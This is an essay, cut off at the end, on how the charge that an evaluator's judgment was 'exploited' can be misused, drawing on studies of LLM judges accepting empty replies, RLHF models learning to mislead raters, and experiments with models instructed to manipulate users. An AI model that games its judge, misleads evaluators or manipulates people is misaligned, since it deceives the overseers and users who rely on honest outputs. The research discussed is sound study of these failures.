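# Safeguards against misuse of the claim that a human evaluator's judgment was exploited

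## What it means to call a judgment exploited, and how the charge is misused

Companies that build AI systems rely on human evaluators to rate, compare or decide between outputs or arguments, and use the results to train, test or govern the systems. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects people's ratings, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and adjusts the AI system until its outputs score well with the reward model. If the system produces a kind of output that people rate highly for a bad reason, training will push it to produce more of that kind.

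People who run evaluations sometimes need to throw out a judgment. They may say it came from an adversarial input, an input that a person or a training process selected because it makes a human or machine judge go wrong. An exploited judgment is a human judgment that results from such an input and not from the merits of what is being judged. The accuser is whoever makes the charge, the judged are the people whose judgments are in question, and a verdict is a finding, under a stated definition, that a particular judgment was exploited.

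The charge is sometimes true and important, but it is also a convenient way to dismiss opinions the accuser dislikes, especially on questions where nobody can look up the right answer.

### Inputs that make a judge go wrong

Machine judges provide the clearest example of an adversarial input. Developers often have one language model grade another: the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns a yes if the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and was producing replies of fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers then tried ten such empty replies on a range of judges.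 Some large open models accepted "Thought process:" alone in roughly 60 to 90% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time.

Retraining largely fixed this. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model answers down to their opening sentences, labelled them as wrong and added them to the judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty replies. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured how often seven open judges without such training accept 14 patterns of this sort. In the paper's training runs, a small model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where an accepted trick gave about 2.6 times the training advantage it gave on easy ones.

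Anyone can see that a colon is not the solution to a mathematics problem, so nobody needs to trust the accuser in a case like this.

Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which evaluators watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in which an AI agent came closer to its goal. They were bad at judging depth on the screen, and in a grasping task the agent learned behaviour that only looked right. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene. Other weaknesses are social. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers that match their existing beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

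### Where a right answer exists

Ground truth is an answer, established independently of the judge, that others can use to check the judgment. Where it exists, exploitation shows up as a measurable rise in approval without a rise in correctness.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for that trace in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; several readers without a time limit had already settled which answer was correct. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, gave them three and ten minutes per item respectively, and compared their judgments of the model's work before and after RLHF. Approval rose by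 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. After RLHF, the model was better at making up supporting evidence, and its faulty programs more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

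Evaluators in the reading task accepted 41% of the wrong answers even before the model had any RLHF, because the task was hard and time was short. A wrong judgment is therefore not necessarily an exploited one. Comparing judgments before and after RLHF supports the claim that training made them worse overall, but it cannot identify which approvals were ordinary mistakes.

Later work has cast doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reading passages had lost most of their text before they reached the model in training. In about 86 to 88% of examples, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model saw no passage. When neither the model nor its grader can determine the answer, the model can learn little except how to sound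 right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in products whose makers trained on user feedback.

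Wen's team stands by its claim. In a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they say that cutting inputs short is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it. That describes some raters fairly, but it is a weaker defence given that the team presented its set-up as standard practice. The reported effects probably overstate the effects of RLHF in general. The dispute does not invalidate the test of comparing approval with correctness. It depended on that test, because outsiders needed correct answers to check the accusation as well as the judgments, and to show where the accusation went too far.

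### Where no answer key exists

Suppose instead that the panel must judge whether it is wrong to eat animals, or how much people alive today owe to people not yet born. An AI system gives an argument, and many panelists change their minds. Approval has gone up, but there is no second measure to compare it with.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, has argued that adversarial inputs probably exist for human values as well. An AI system might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or place people in situations so unfamiliar that their values give more or less random answers. Dai also thinks attack is easier than defence, because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a clear account of that difference.

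One reader objected that the comparison with machines does not hold. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with what is in the picture. But if the aim is to build AI that serves a person's values, those values are the ground truth, and it is hard to see how a value system can be wrong by its own standard. The reader added that even if a value system ranked two very strange situations at random, the ranking could not be a mistake according to that system.

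Dai admitted to having no formal answer and offered two informal ones. The first was that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value someone learned as a child in familiar circumstances has a better claim to be really theirs than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Dai also suggested that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation rather than the situation itself, so a judgment can be wrong because the picture is inaccurate. This second reply seems stronger, since it explains some apparent errors of value as errors of understanding, which other people can sometimes point out. To use the first, an accuser has to decide which of another person's values are the real ones, and two accusers with different intuitions will decide differently.

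Dai raised a practical problem in an exchange with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the video-clip experiment. Christiano had imagined a future where automated systems read a message before its recipient does and report its intended effect. Dai asked how these systems would handle an attacker whose AI talks philosophy with Christiano over a long period, much as a friend would, to convert him to some ideology and have him spread it. Nothing in the conversation would have to look like an attack. The best filter Dai could think of would model what an uncompromised Wei Dai might naturally say, and flag anything outside that range, or near its edge, as a sign that someone had compromised him.

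But people also change their minds honestly, so the model would have to predict those changes too, and it would get some wrong. Suppose Dai thinks through a moral question and reaches a conclusion the model did not expect. His own AI would warn him that mentioning it to Christiano will raise suspicion and increase his risk of being blocked, so he might well keep quiet. If enough people did the same, the filters' predictions would shape moral thinking more than people's own reasoning did. People could not easily fix the filter by discussing it, because someone who argues that its model is mistaken looks the same as someone trying to tamper with it, so a bad model adopted early could stay in place permanently.

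Christiano answered that he would examine a message's effects rather than model its sender, though he granted that against this particular attack his proposal would look a lot like Dai's filter. The exchange is a thought experiment about future technology, but a laboratory that drops every rater whose answer moved in an unexpected direction is already using a crude version of the same filter.

### What entitles the accuser to know better

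Political theorists have argued for more than a century about a similar charge, "false consciousness", the idea that people who suffer under a social order may accept it because they misjudge their own interests. Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, states the standard objection: what entitles the theorist to assume a standpoint of truth, and so to know better than the person concerned what that person ought to think? Rosen criticizes the theory but does not think this objection defeats it. People judge their own earlier thoughts and feelings right or wrong all the time, and he sees no reason in principle why they may not judge other people's in the same way. But they have no vantage point that guarantees objectivity, so they must justify each such judgment.

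The weight of that burden depends on the standard the accuser uses. McCoy (2014), in *“False Consciousness” and Democracy*, separates two charges that usually share a name. "Deep" false consciousness is a mistake about what is good for oneself, and an observer needs some theory of what is good for people to allege it. "Shallow" false consciousness is a mistake about how to reach one's own aims. McCoy illustrates the difference with two examples from the political theorist Steven Lukes. Working-class Americans who vote on abortion rather than on their wages may have other priorities, and Lukes thinks it arbitrary to call them deluded. The charge better fits a man who lives on Social Security and Medicare while supporting policies that would endanger both, provided he wants to keep them.

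This partly answers the objection to Dai. A person's judgment can be wrong by their own standard when it rests on a false belief about what serves their aims, and an accuser can try to show this without claiming superior insight into morality. The answer is incomplete because evaluators of a moral argument are often judging the aims themselves.

### Three misuses

An accuser can call a judgment exploited without justifying the charge, by reasoning backwards from the judgment's conclusion. Rosen describes a political version of this reasoning, in which contemporary societies are oppressive and their members accept them, so their members must suffer from false consciousness. He calls the last step highly dubious even for someone who grants the first. In AI evaluation, the reasoning would be that a moral view is wrong and the panel adopted it after reading an AI system's argument, so the argument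 exploited the panel. Nothing in this reasoning concerns how the argument affected its readers. A correct conclusion doesn't show that a judgment was free of exploitation, either. Rosen imagines a society that believes the earth goes round the sun because it identifies the sun with its ruler and the earth with his subjects. The belief is true, but the reasons for it have nothing to do with astronomy. An adversarial input could likewise lead a panel to the right answer, so a definition of exploitation has to depend on something other than whether the accuser agrees with the judgment.

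A self-sealing charge is an accusation of exploitation that treats the accused person's denial as further proof. The model is an old complaint about psychoanalysis, which Freud (1937) repeats and answers in *Constructions in Analysis*. A critic had said that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients, because they take a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as proof that it is right and treat rejection as resistance, which also proves it right. This caricatures Freud's position. He says that he distrusts a patient's "Yes" as much as a "No", that a "No" is "no evidence of the correctness of a construction", and that he waits for indirect signs, such as new memories that extend the interpretation. He counts it against an interpretation if the patient stays unmoved and says neither yes nor no.

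Freud leaves the patient little room to disagree. He allows that a "No" expresses legitimate disagreement "in some rare cases", but he usually takes it to mean that the interpretation is incomplete, and only the analyst reads the indirect signs. A rater who says "I checked the argument and I still find it convincing" is in much the same position if the accuser replies that a well-manipulated person would say exactly that. The reply is true, but it proves nothing, because a person with good reasons would say the same. One can test any such charge by asking the accuser what the person accused of being manipulated could say or show that would lower the accuser's confidence. If nothing would, the accuser is not treating that person's denial as evidence.

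The third misuse is to choose the criteria once the result is known. Human judgment has so many documented weaknesses that an accuser can nearly always find one to fit. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approve flawed answers because they are assertive, flattering or long. Suppose a panel prefers the essay on assisted dying that the laboratory hoped it would reject. If the essay is long, the accuser can say that its length swayed the panel. If it is short, the accuser can say that the difficulties were hidden, and if it is confident or agreeable, the accuser can cite research on those traits too. These weaknesses are real, but the accuser has learned nothing about this panel, because the same charge could have been made whatever it preferred. An accuser can do this without bad faith. When Chandna's team questioned whether the misleading behaviour in the 2024 study was really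 "unintended", Wen's team replied that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may debate where to draw the line. That is reasonable, but by then the result was known, so everyone could see where the line had to be drawn to get the classification they needed.

### Two errors and five requirements

Whoever rules on a charge of exploitation can make two kinds of error. They can throw out a sound judgment (a false dismissal) or let an exploited judgment keep counting (a missed exploitation). A broader definition of exploitation usually leads to fewer missed exploitations but more false dismissals, and a narrower one does the reverse. The number of each also depends on how common exploitation is. Zhao's team could measure both errors. They checked that their retrained judges rejected empty replies and had not become too ready to reject good ones. Nobody can count either error directly on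 a contested moral question.

A missed exploitation is also easier to challenge than a false dismissal, because the people who disagree with the judgment can still object to it. A false dismissal removes the dissenters from the record, along with any objections they might have made to the definition used to dismiss them.

Five requirements make the charge of exploitation harder to abuse. Most of the evidence for them comes from psychology, law, medicine and platform regulation, and applies to AI evaluation only by analogy. The accuser must fix the criteria in advance, before anyone knows whose judgments will meet them. The same criteria must apply to the accuser's own judgments and to those the accuser welcomes. Someone independent of the accuser must decide whether a judgment meets the criteria. The evaluator must have a right to see the charge and contest it before someone who can change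 the verdict. The accuser must disclose who benefits if the judgment no longer counts.

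## Deciding what the definition should test for

A laboratory that writes its criteria in advance and applies them to everyone can still treat people unfairly if the criteria test for the wrong thing. An outcome criterion tests what a person came to believe or do, or how much they changed. A process criterion tests how someone influenced them, for instance by making a false statement or hiding who paid for a message. A laboratory could also explain the influence to the raters and ask whether they still stand by their judgment.

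Suppose a laboratory asks a panel of meat-eaters to read an AI system's argument that eating meat is wrong. Many come to agree, and the laboratory, surprised, suspects that the argument exploited them. The number of honestly persuaded panelists whose judgments it discounts will depend heavily on the kind of criterion it uses to identify exploitation.

### Conclusions and large changes of mind

The simplest criterion counts a judgment as exploited if it is wrong. The ethics of eating meat has no agreed answer to check against, so the laboratory would have to supply one. If it defines an exploited judgment as one that departs from the considered view of its own ethics staff, every panel member persuaded by the argument may count as exploited, however the argument persuaded them. This criterion is the easiest to misuse against honest disagreement because it measures only whether evaluators disagree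 with the staff.

A laboratory can test for the size of the change without saying which view is right, but this test favors the opinion the panel started with. Suppose a panel of meat eaters reads an argument about pig farming, and the laboratory discards anyone who moves more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who learns for the first time how farms keep pigs may have good reason to move 60 points. The rule would remove the people the argument convinced and keep those who held firm, including any who barely read it.

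### The Google DeepMind experiments

The best evidence on how process and outcome diverge comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

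Everyone first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, the control group, then read a set of cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model with secret instructions to argue for one side. Under "explicit steering", the instructions also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The cards also favoured one side, so the control group shows the effect of a short one-sided text rather than what people would have thought if left alone.

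Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the side that the model or the cards favoured. Participants could also act by signing a petition (in the policy studies) or asking to see an adviser (in the others), and by committing part of their bonus payment to a cause, an investment or a supplement trial.

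The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high as among people who read the cards, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

| Domain | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | View strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
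| Public policy | View flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Public policy | Petition signed | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy | Money committed | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | View strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | View flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Adviser requested | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
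| Finance | Money committed | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | View strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | View flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Adviser requested | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Money committed | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

In the policy studies, an AI judge also searched the model's replies for eight "manipulative cues", such as appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering, where the model was ordered to manipulate, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Among people who began on the other side, 31% flipped after reading the cards, 46% after talking to the model under non-explicit steering, and about 49% under explicit steering. A process criterion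 based on these cues would treat the two groups of participants who talked to the model very differently, but an outcome criterion would treat them almost alike.

Individual cues were not consistently associated with success either. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are correlations, which the team did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting. Still, an accuser cannot assume that a frightening passage persuaded the person who read it.

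The finding rests on less evidence than the size of the project suggests, because the team counted cues only in the policy conversations. In the health conversations, 55% of people who began on the other side switched sides under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering, a significant difference. So orders to manipulate sometimes matter, but nobody measured whether the cues were the reason.

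The finance results show how a rule based on the size of the change could go wrong. Only 17% of card readers strengthened their view, compared with 42% and 49% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. If so, a rule against large changes would most affect the people who had learned the most. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts changes of mind from good arguments as well as from manipulation.

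A threshold set in one country would not work well in another. Of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference in outcomes. A laboratory that set its threshold using British raters could discard a very different share of Indian raters, perhaps for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

### Who decided what counts as a cue

A process criterion avoids some of this trouble, but someone has to write the list of forbidden methods. The eight cues came from a 2024 framework that shares authors with the experiments. The team narrowed the framework to these eight after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who judged these cues the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. That procedure is reasonable for measuring how a model behaves, which was the researchers' aim, but it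 would need much more scrutiny if a laboratory used the same list to decide whose opinions count.

The definition of an appeal to guilt covers making someone feel that they have "done something wrong, acted immorally, or caused harm to others", with no exception for people who have in fact caused harm. An argument against eating meat can hardly avoid making people who eat it feel this way, whereas an argument for eating meat has no need of guilt. The laboratory with the unwelcome panel could therefore adopt the list unchanged, discard the evaluators who were persuaded, and truthfully say that it had followed a published definition. The definition of an appeal to fear is safer because it requires the speaker to exaggerate or invent a danger, which people on both sides can check.

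A similar problem arises within the experiments. One American topic was whether the government should stop funding the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, and a standard argument for ending the funding is that their coverage is politically biased. One of the eight cues is raising doubts about information from those around the user, including the news media, so a model that argues for this side will come close to using that cue just by making its case.

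People also disagree about when a cue is present. On clear examples, the AI judge was about 95% accurate against expert labels. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against human labels fell to 57%. The researchers then had experts label a small sample of the hard cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.15 between experts and the AI judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign that the judge had a more stable grasp of the cues. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, so a verdict on a borderline message could depend mostly on who reads it.

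The judge found cues in 1.9% of replies even in simulated conversations where the model had no side to argue and only had to help someone decide.

### Predictable influence

In his exchange with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano suggested treating a message as suspect if it moves the reader in a direction the sender could predict, and so makes the reader's view less informative. This test does not need a list of methods.

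Three quantities help explain the idea. X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal reflection. X′ is the judgment they actually give. X″ is the best guess about X that someone else, such as the person's AI assistant, forms after seeing X′. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well. Christiano argues that this fails if the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, because the assistant can tell which way the message shifts X′ and allow for it. The attacker therefore cannot expect to move X″ in any chosen direction.

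Suppose the ideal answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and an undisturbed rater gives the ideal answer 80% of the time. If the rater says yes, the assistant's confidence in yes rises from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a message makes raters say yes 95% of the time when yes is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. A yes then raises the assistant's confidence to only about 53%, and the occasional no lowers it to 25%. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, its confidence still averages 50%, so the attacker has gained nothing, but the rater's answer now provides almost no evidence about which answer is right.

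This criterion has an advantage over the other outcome criteria because nobody has to declare the conclusion wrong, and the rater's judgment can be given less weight but kept in the record.

Christiano acknowledged that the ideal reflection X depends on has no definition. He thought people may do this reflection together, which would make deviations from it harder to identify. He noted that an AI's deference to a person is quite different from treating that person's judgments as evidence. He also noted that the assistant can learn about X from other people's behaviour, but that an attacker may know more about those people than the assistant does.

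He also described an attack that would be hard for the test to handle. The attacker drafts several things a person might naturally say and sends the most persuasive one. An equally capable defender can tell that the remark favours a conclusion. But the defender never saw the rejected drafts, so it may not know whether the remark is suspiciously persuasive or whether honest reflection would lead to the same conclusion. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things other people know and the defender does not. He also thought that over several messages the defender might notice that the errors tend to favour the same side.

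The larger problem for an evaluator is that the effects of good arguments are predictable too. A teacher with a sound proof knows what the class will conclude. In the illustration, the result depends on how often the message would persuade people if its conclusion were wrong. If that figure were 10% instead of 85%, a yes would raise the assistant's confidence to about 90%, higher than it would be with no message at all. Nobody can measure that figure on a contested moral question. A laboratory could assume 85% for the argument against meat and 10% for the argument in favour, and a yes to the first would then count as much weaker evidence than a yes to the second. Dai's imagined filter depended on a similar guess.

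### Asking people whether they still agree

Another approach is to tell the raters how someone influenced them and see whether they still endorse their judgment. This is appealing because it applies the raters' own standards and leaves the final decision to them. It also fits the idea that a judgment is defective when it depends on something the person would reject if they knew about it.

Some evidence suggests that such information affects people's judgments. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI system that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that named the system's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the system's objective than those of people without the interface, and they thought the advice more biased and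 the system less ethical and less reliable.

The warnings came during the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether people take back a judgment they have already made. More importantly, a warning is also an attempt to influence someone. The system was harmful in both groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the same warnings would have turned people against honest advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that badly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical.

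That leaves a lot of room for abuse. The laboratory could tell the raters who were persuaded by the argument against meat that it "used emotional pressure to override your judgment" and ask whether they still agree with it. Some would say no out of embarrassment, and the laboratory would count them as exploited. It could then say that those who still agreed were still under the influence, so no answer could count against the charge. A fairer version would give raters only facts, such as which statements were false and who commissioned the argument, and would accept their answer either way.

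Asking people whether they liked the conversation is no substitute for explaining it to them. In the DeepMind policy studies, participants rated the model told to manipulate 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the version without that instruction 4.25.

### When researchers and users disagree

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, shows how hard it is to interpret people's continuing approval. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these results. Another Claude model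 rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe forms, in 0.076% of conversations.

The team also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values, because the signs of this often included expressions of regret.

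The researchers' labels and the users' ratings therefore conflict, and either could be mistaken. Sharma and colleagues say that the pattern may expose a weakness in training on short-term approval, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". We can't use their labels to tell which reading is right, because a conversation counts as severe for value judgments if the user systematically hands moral judgment over to the AI. This is a description of deference, which the researchers say is not necessarily harmful.

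It also matters here that a team led from Anthropic wrote the definitions and an Anthropic model applied them. The definitions depend on the view that people must discover values for themselves, which the researchers connect with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Someone who thinks scripture or community elders should settle moral questions would not accept that view. The check on the AI ratings was also lenient. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, even though the study flags a conversation based on which side of that line it falls.

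Most users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them, which the researchers take to suggest that these users did not recognise the distortion. This is a fair inference about someone who thinks that a dead person is alive and stalking them, because other people can check whether that is true. It would be a poor inference about a moral view, because both regret and the lack of it would count as proof of distortion. The researchers found no cases in the main sample in which a user's value judgments had become distorted, but warned that this was not evidence that none existed. That caution is appropriate in a study of what AI systems do, but if a laboratory used the same labels to discard people's judgments, no result could show that a person's judgment was undistorted.

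### What European law requires

Legislators faced the same choice between process and outcome when writing the European Union's AI Act, and they required both. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The techniques must also lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

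The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament pressed for the wider wording. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they succeed in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

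Under these guidelines, all the conditions must be met at the same time, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The Commission wants a narrow reading, on the grounds that violations of Article 5 interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), it described the guidelines as non-binding and left authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

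The guidelines also separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion may appeal to "reason and emotions", but it is open about the AI system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses or cognitive biases. An accurate and openly sponsored argument that makes meat-eaters feel guilty could well be lawful persuasion, although it would contain one of DeepMind's manipulative cues. The reference to cognitive biases is less helpful, because an accuser can choose which bias to cite after the fact.

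The structure of Article 5 is worth borrowing, but its wording would make a poor definition for a rating panel. A change of opinion about meat is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban would rarely apply. The phrase about decisions people would not otherwise have taken doesn't by itself separate exploitation from persuasion, because every successful argument has that effect. A laboratory could instead require a specific method that people on both sides can recognise, such as a false statement about how farms treat animals or a concealed sponsor, and evidence that the method changed the result. It could get that evidence by showing some raters the argument with the false statement and others the same argument without it, although this would show only an effect on the group and not which raters were swayed.

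A definition of this kind gives an accuser far fewer grounds for a claim than one that tests for conclusions, large changes of mind or feelings of guilt. But it also misses more exploitation. For example, it would not cover a system that openly argues for one side, makes only true statements and chooses among them with more skill than any human advocate.

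## Fixing the criteria before anyone knows whom they will catch

A definition of exploitation may require a specific method, such as a false statement, and evidence that the method changed the result. The accuser must still make many decisions, including whether a misleading average counts as a false statement and how large a change matters. A laboratory that makes these decisions after reading the panel's answers can often find a combination that removes the answers it dislikes.

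Suppose an accuser can choose among ten known weaknesses of human judgment, and each happens to fit one honest argument in five. An accuser who names one weakness before seeing the arguments will wrongly suspect 20% of the honest ones, but an accuser who chooses afterwards will find at least one weakness that fits in about 89% of them, if the ten occur independently (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

### What to write down

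The text has to settle six things, and the table shows how a laboratory might do so for a panel of meat-eaters about to read an AI system's argument against eating meat.

| What the text settles | Example | What an accuser could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria | The argument makes a false statement about how farms treat animals | Cite whichever weakness fits the unwelcome answers |
| The evidence for each | Two fact-checkers, one chosen by each side, agree that the statement is false | Treat a disputed claim as a false one |
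| The threshold | Agreement is at least 10 percentage points higher among raters who saw the statement than among raters who saw the argument without it | Call any difference proof |
| Who applies them | A named person outside the laboratory | Look for a sympathetic judge once the answers are in |
| What follows from a verdict | The laboratory sets aside the whole panel's result and repeats the exercise with a corrected argument | Discard only the raters who changed their minds |
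| How the text may change | For later panels only, with published reasons | Reword a criterion to fit the case |

The comparison between groups cannot show which raters the false statement swayed. The point laboratories are most likely to forget is that the comparison therefore gives no grounds for keeping the unpersuaded raters and dropping the rest.

The laboratory should fix the criteria before the raters answer, not just before the verdict. It also needs to be able to prove the date, which it can do by giving a copy to someone outside the laboratory.

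### Changing the job to suit the applicant

The best-known experiments on people who choose criteria after the fact concern hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman applying to be police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little experience of the streets. Participants saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same background, but they gave more weight to whichever background the man had. They did not do this for the woman. Those who shifted the criteria most in the man's favour also tended to think themselves the most objective.

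In their third experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to commit to hiring criteria before assessing anyone, and this eliminated the discrimination against the woman. But the experiments used small samples, so the result needs confirmation.

A later and larger study, *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), did not reproduce the basic effect. It combined materials from the first police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up, and Uhlmann himself was on the team. Men slightly favoured the female applicant, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and women showed no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which qualifications participants called important. Participants who thought themselves highly objective did bend the criteria, but in the woman's favour.

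Tierney and colleagues offer several explanations, including a possible change in attitudes over 15 years. People who had taken part in similar studies before were also more likely to favour the woman, perhaps because they recognised the set-up and did not want to look sexist. Whatever the reason, the 2005 experiments no longer support a general claim that people redefine jobs to suit men. The new study did not repeat the commitment test, so that result still depends on the original small sample.

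The team also asked 194 scientists to predict the result, and 184 expected men to discriminate against the female applicant. A safeguard that corrected for the bias they expected would have made matters slightly worse. Fixing the criteria first doesn't require anyone to know which way the people applying them will lean.

### Committing before the results are known

An experiment on how people judge research provides better evidence for commitment. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) gave 1,514 adults descriptions of studies that compared day care with care at home. One study assigned children to groups at random and another matched similar children statistically. Some participants said which method they trusted more before they learned what the studies had found. Participants who did not do this thought better of research that agreed with their existing beliefs. Those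 who committed first showed no such preference, and they changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence.

Tierney and colleagues re-analysed the data to see whether people were defending their beliefs or their hopes. They looked at people who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. These people judged the studies by their beliefs rather than their hopes. If accusers behave similarly, an accuser with nothing to gain from a verdict may still find fault with an argument just because its conclusion looks wrong.

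Some psychologists defend this habit as rational because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a faulty study. This defense is reasonable for day care, where further research can correct a mistaken belief. It is much weaker for the ethics of eating meat, because the laboratory convened the panel to find out what people think after hearing the argument, and an accuser who starts from the conclusion has already decided what those people should think.

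But asking people to think up criteria first may not be enough. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 ways of reducing favouritism in four rounds with more than 20,000 participants. Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society, using two grade averages, an interview score, a recommendation and a photograph. The researchers made half the applicants slightly better qualified, so every decision had a right answer. Without help, participants got about two-thirds of the decisions right and favoured attractive applicants.

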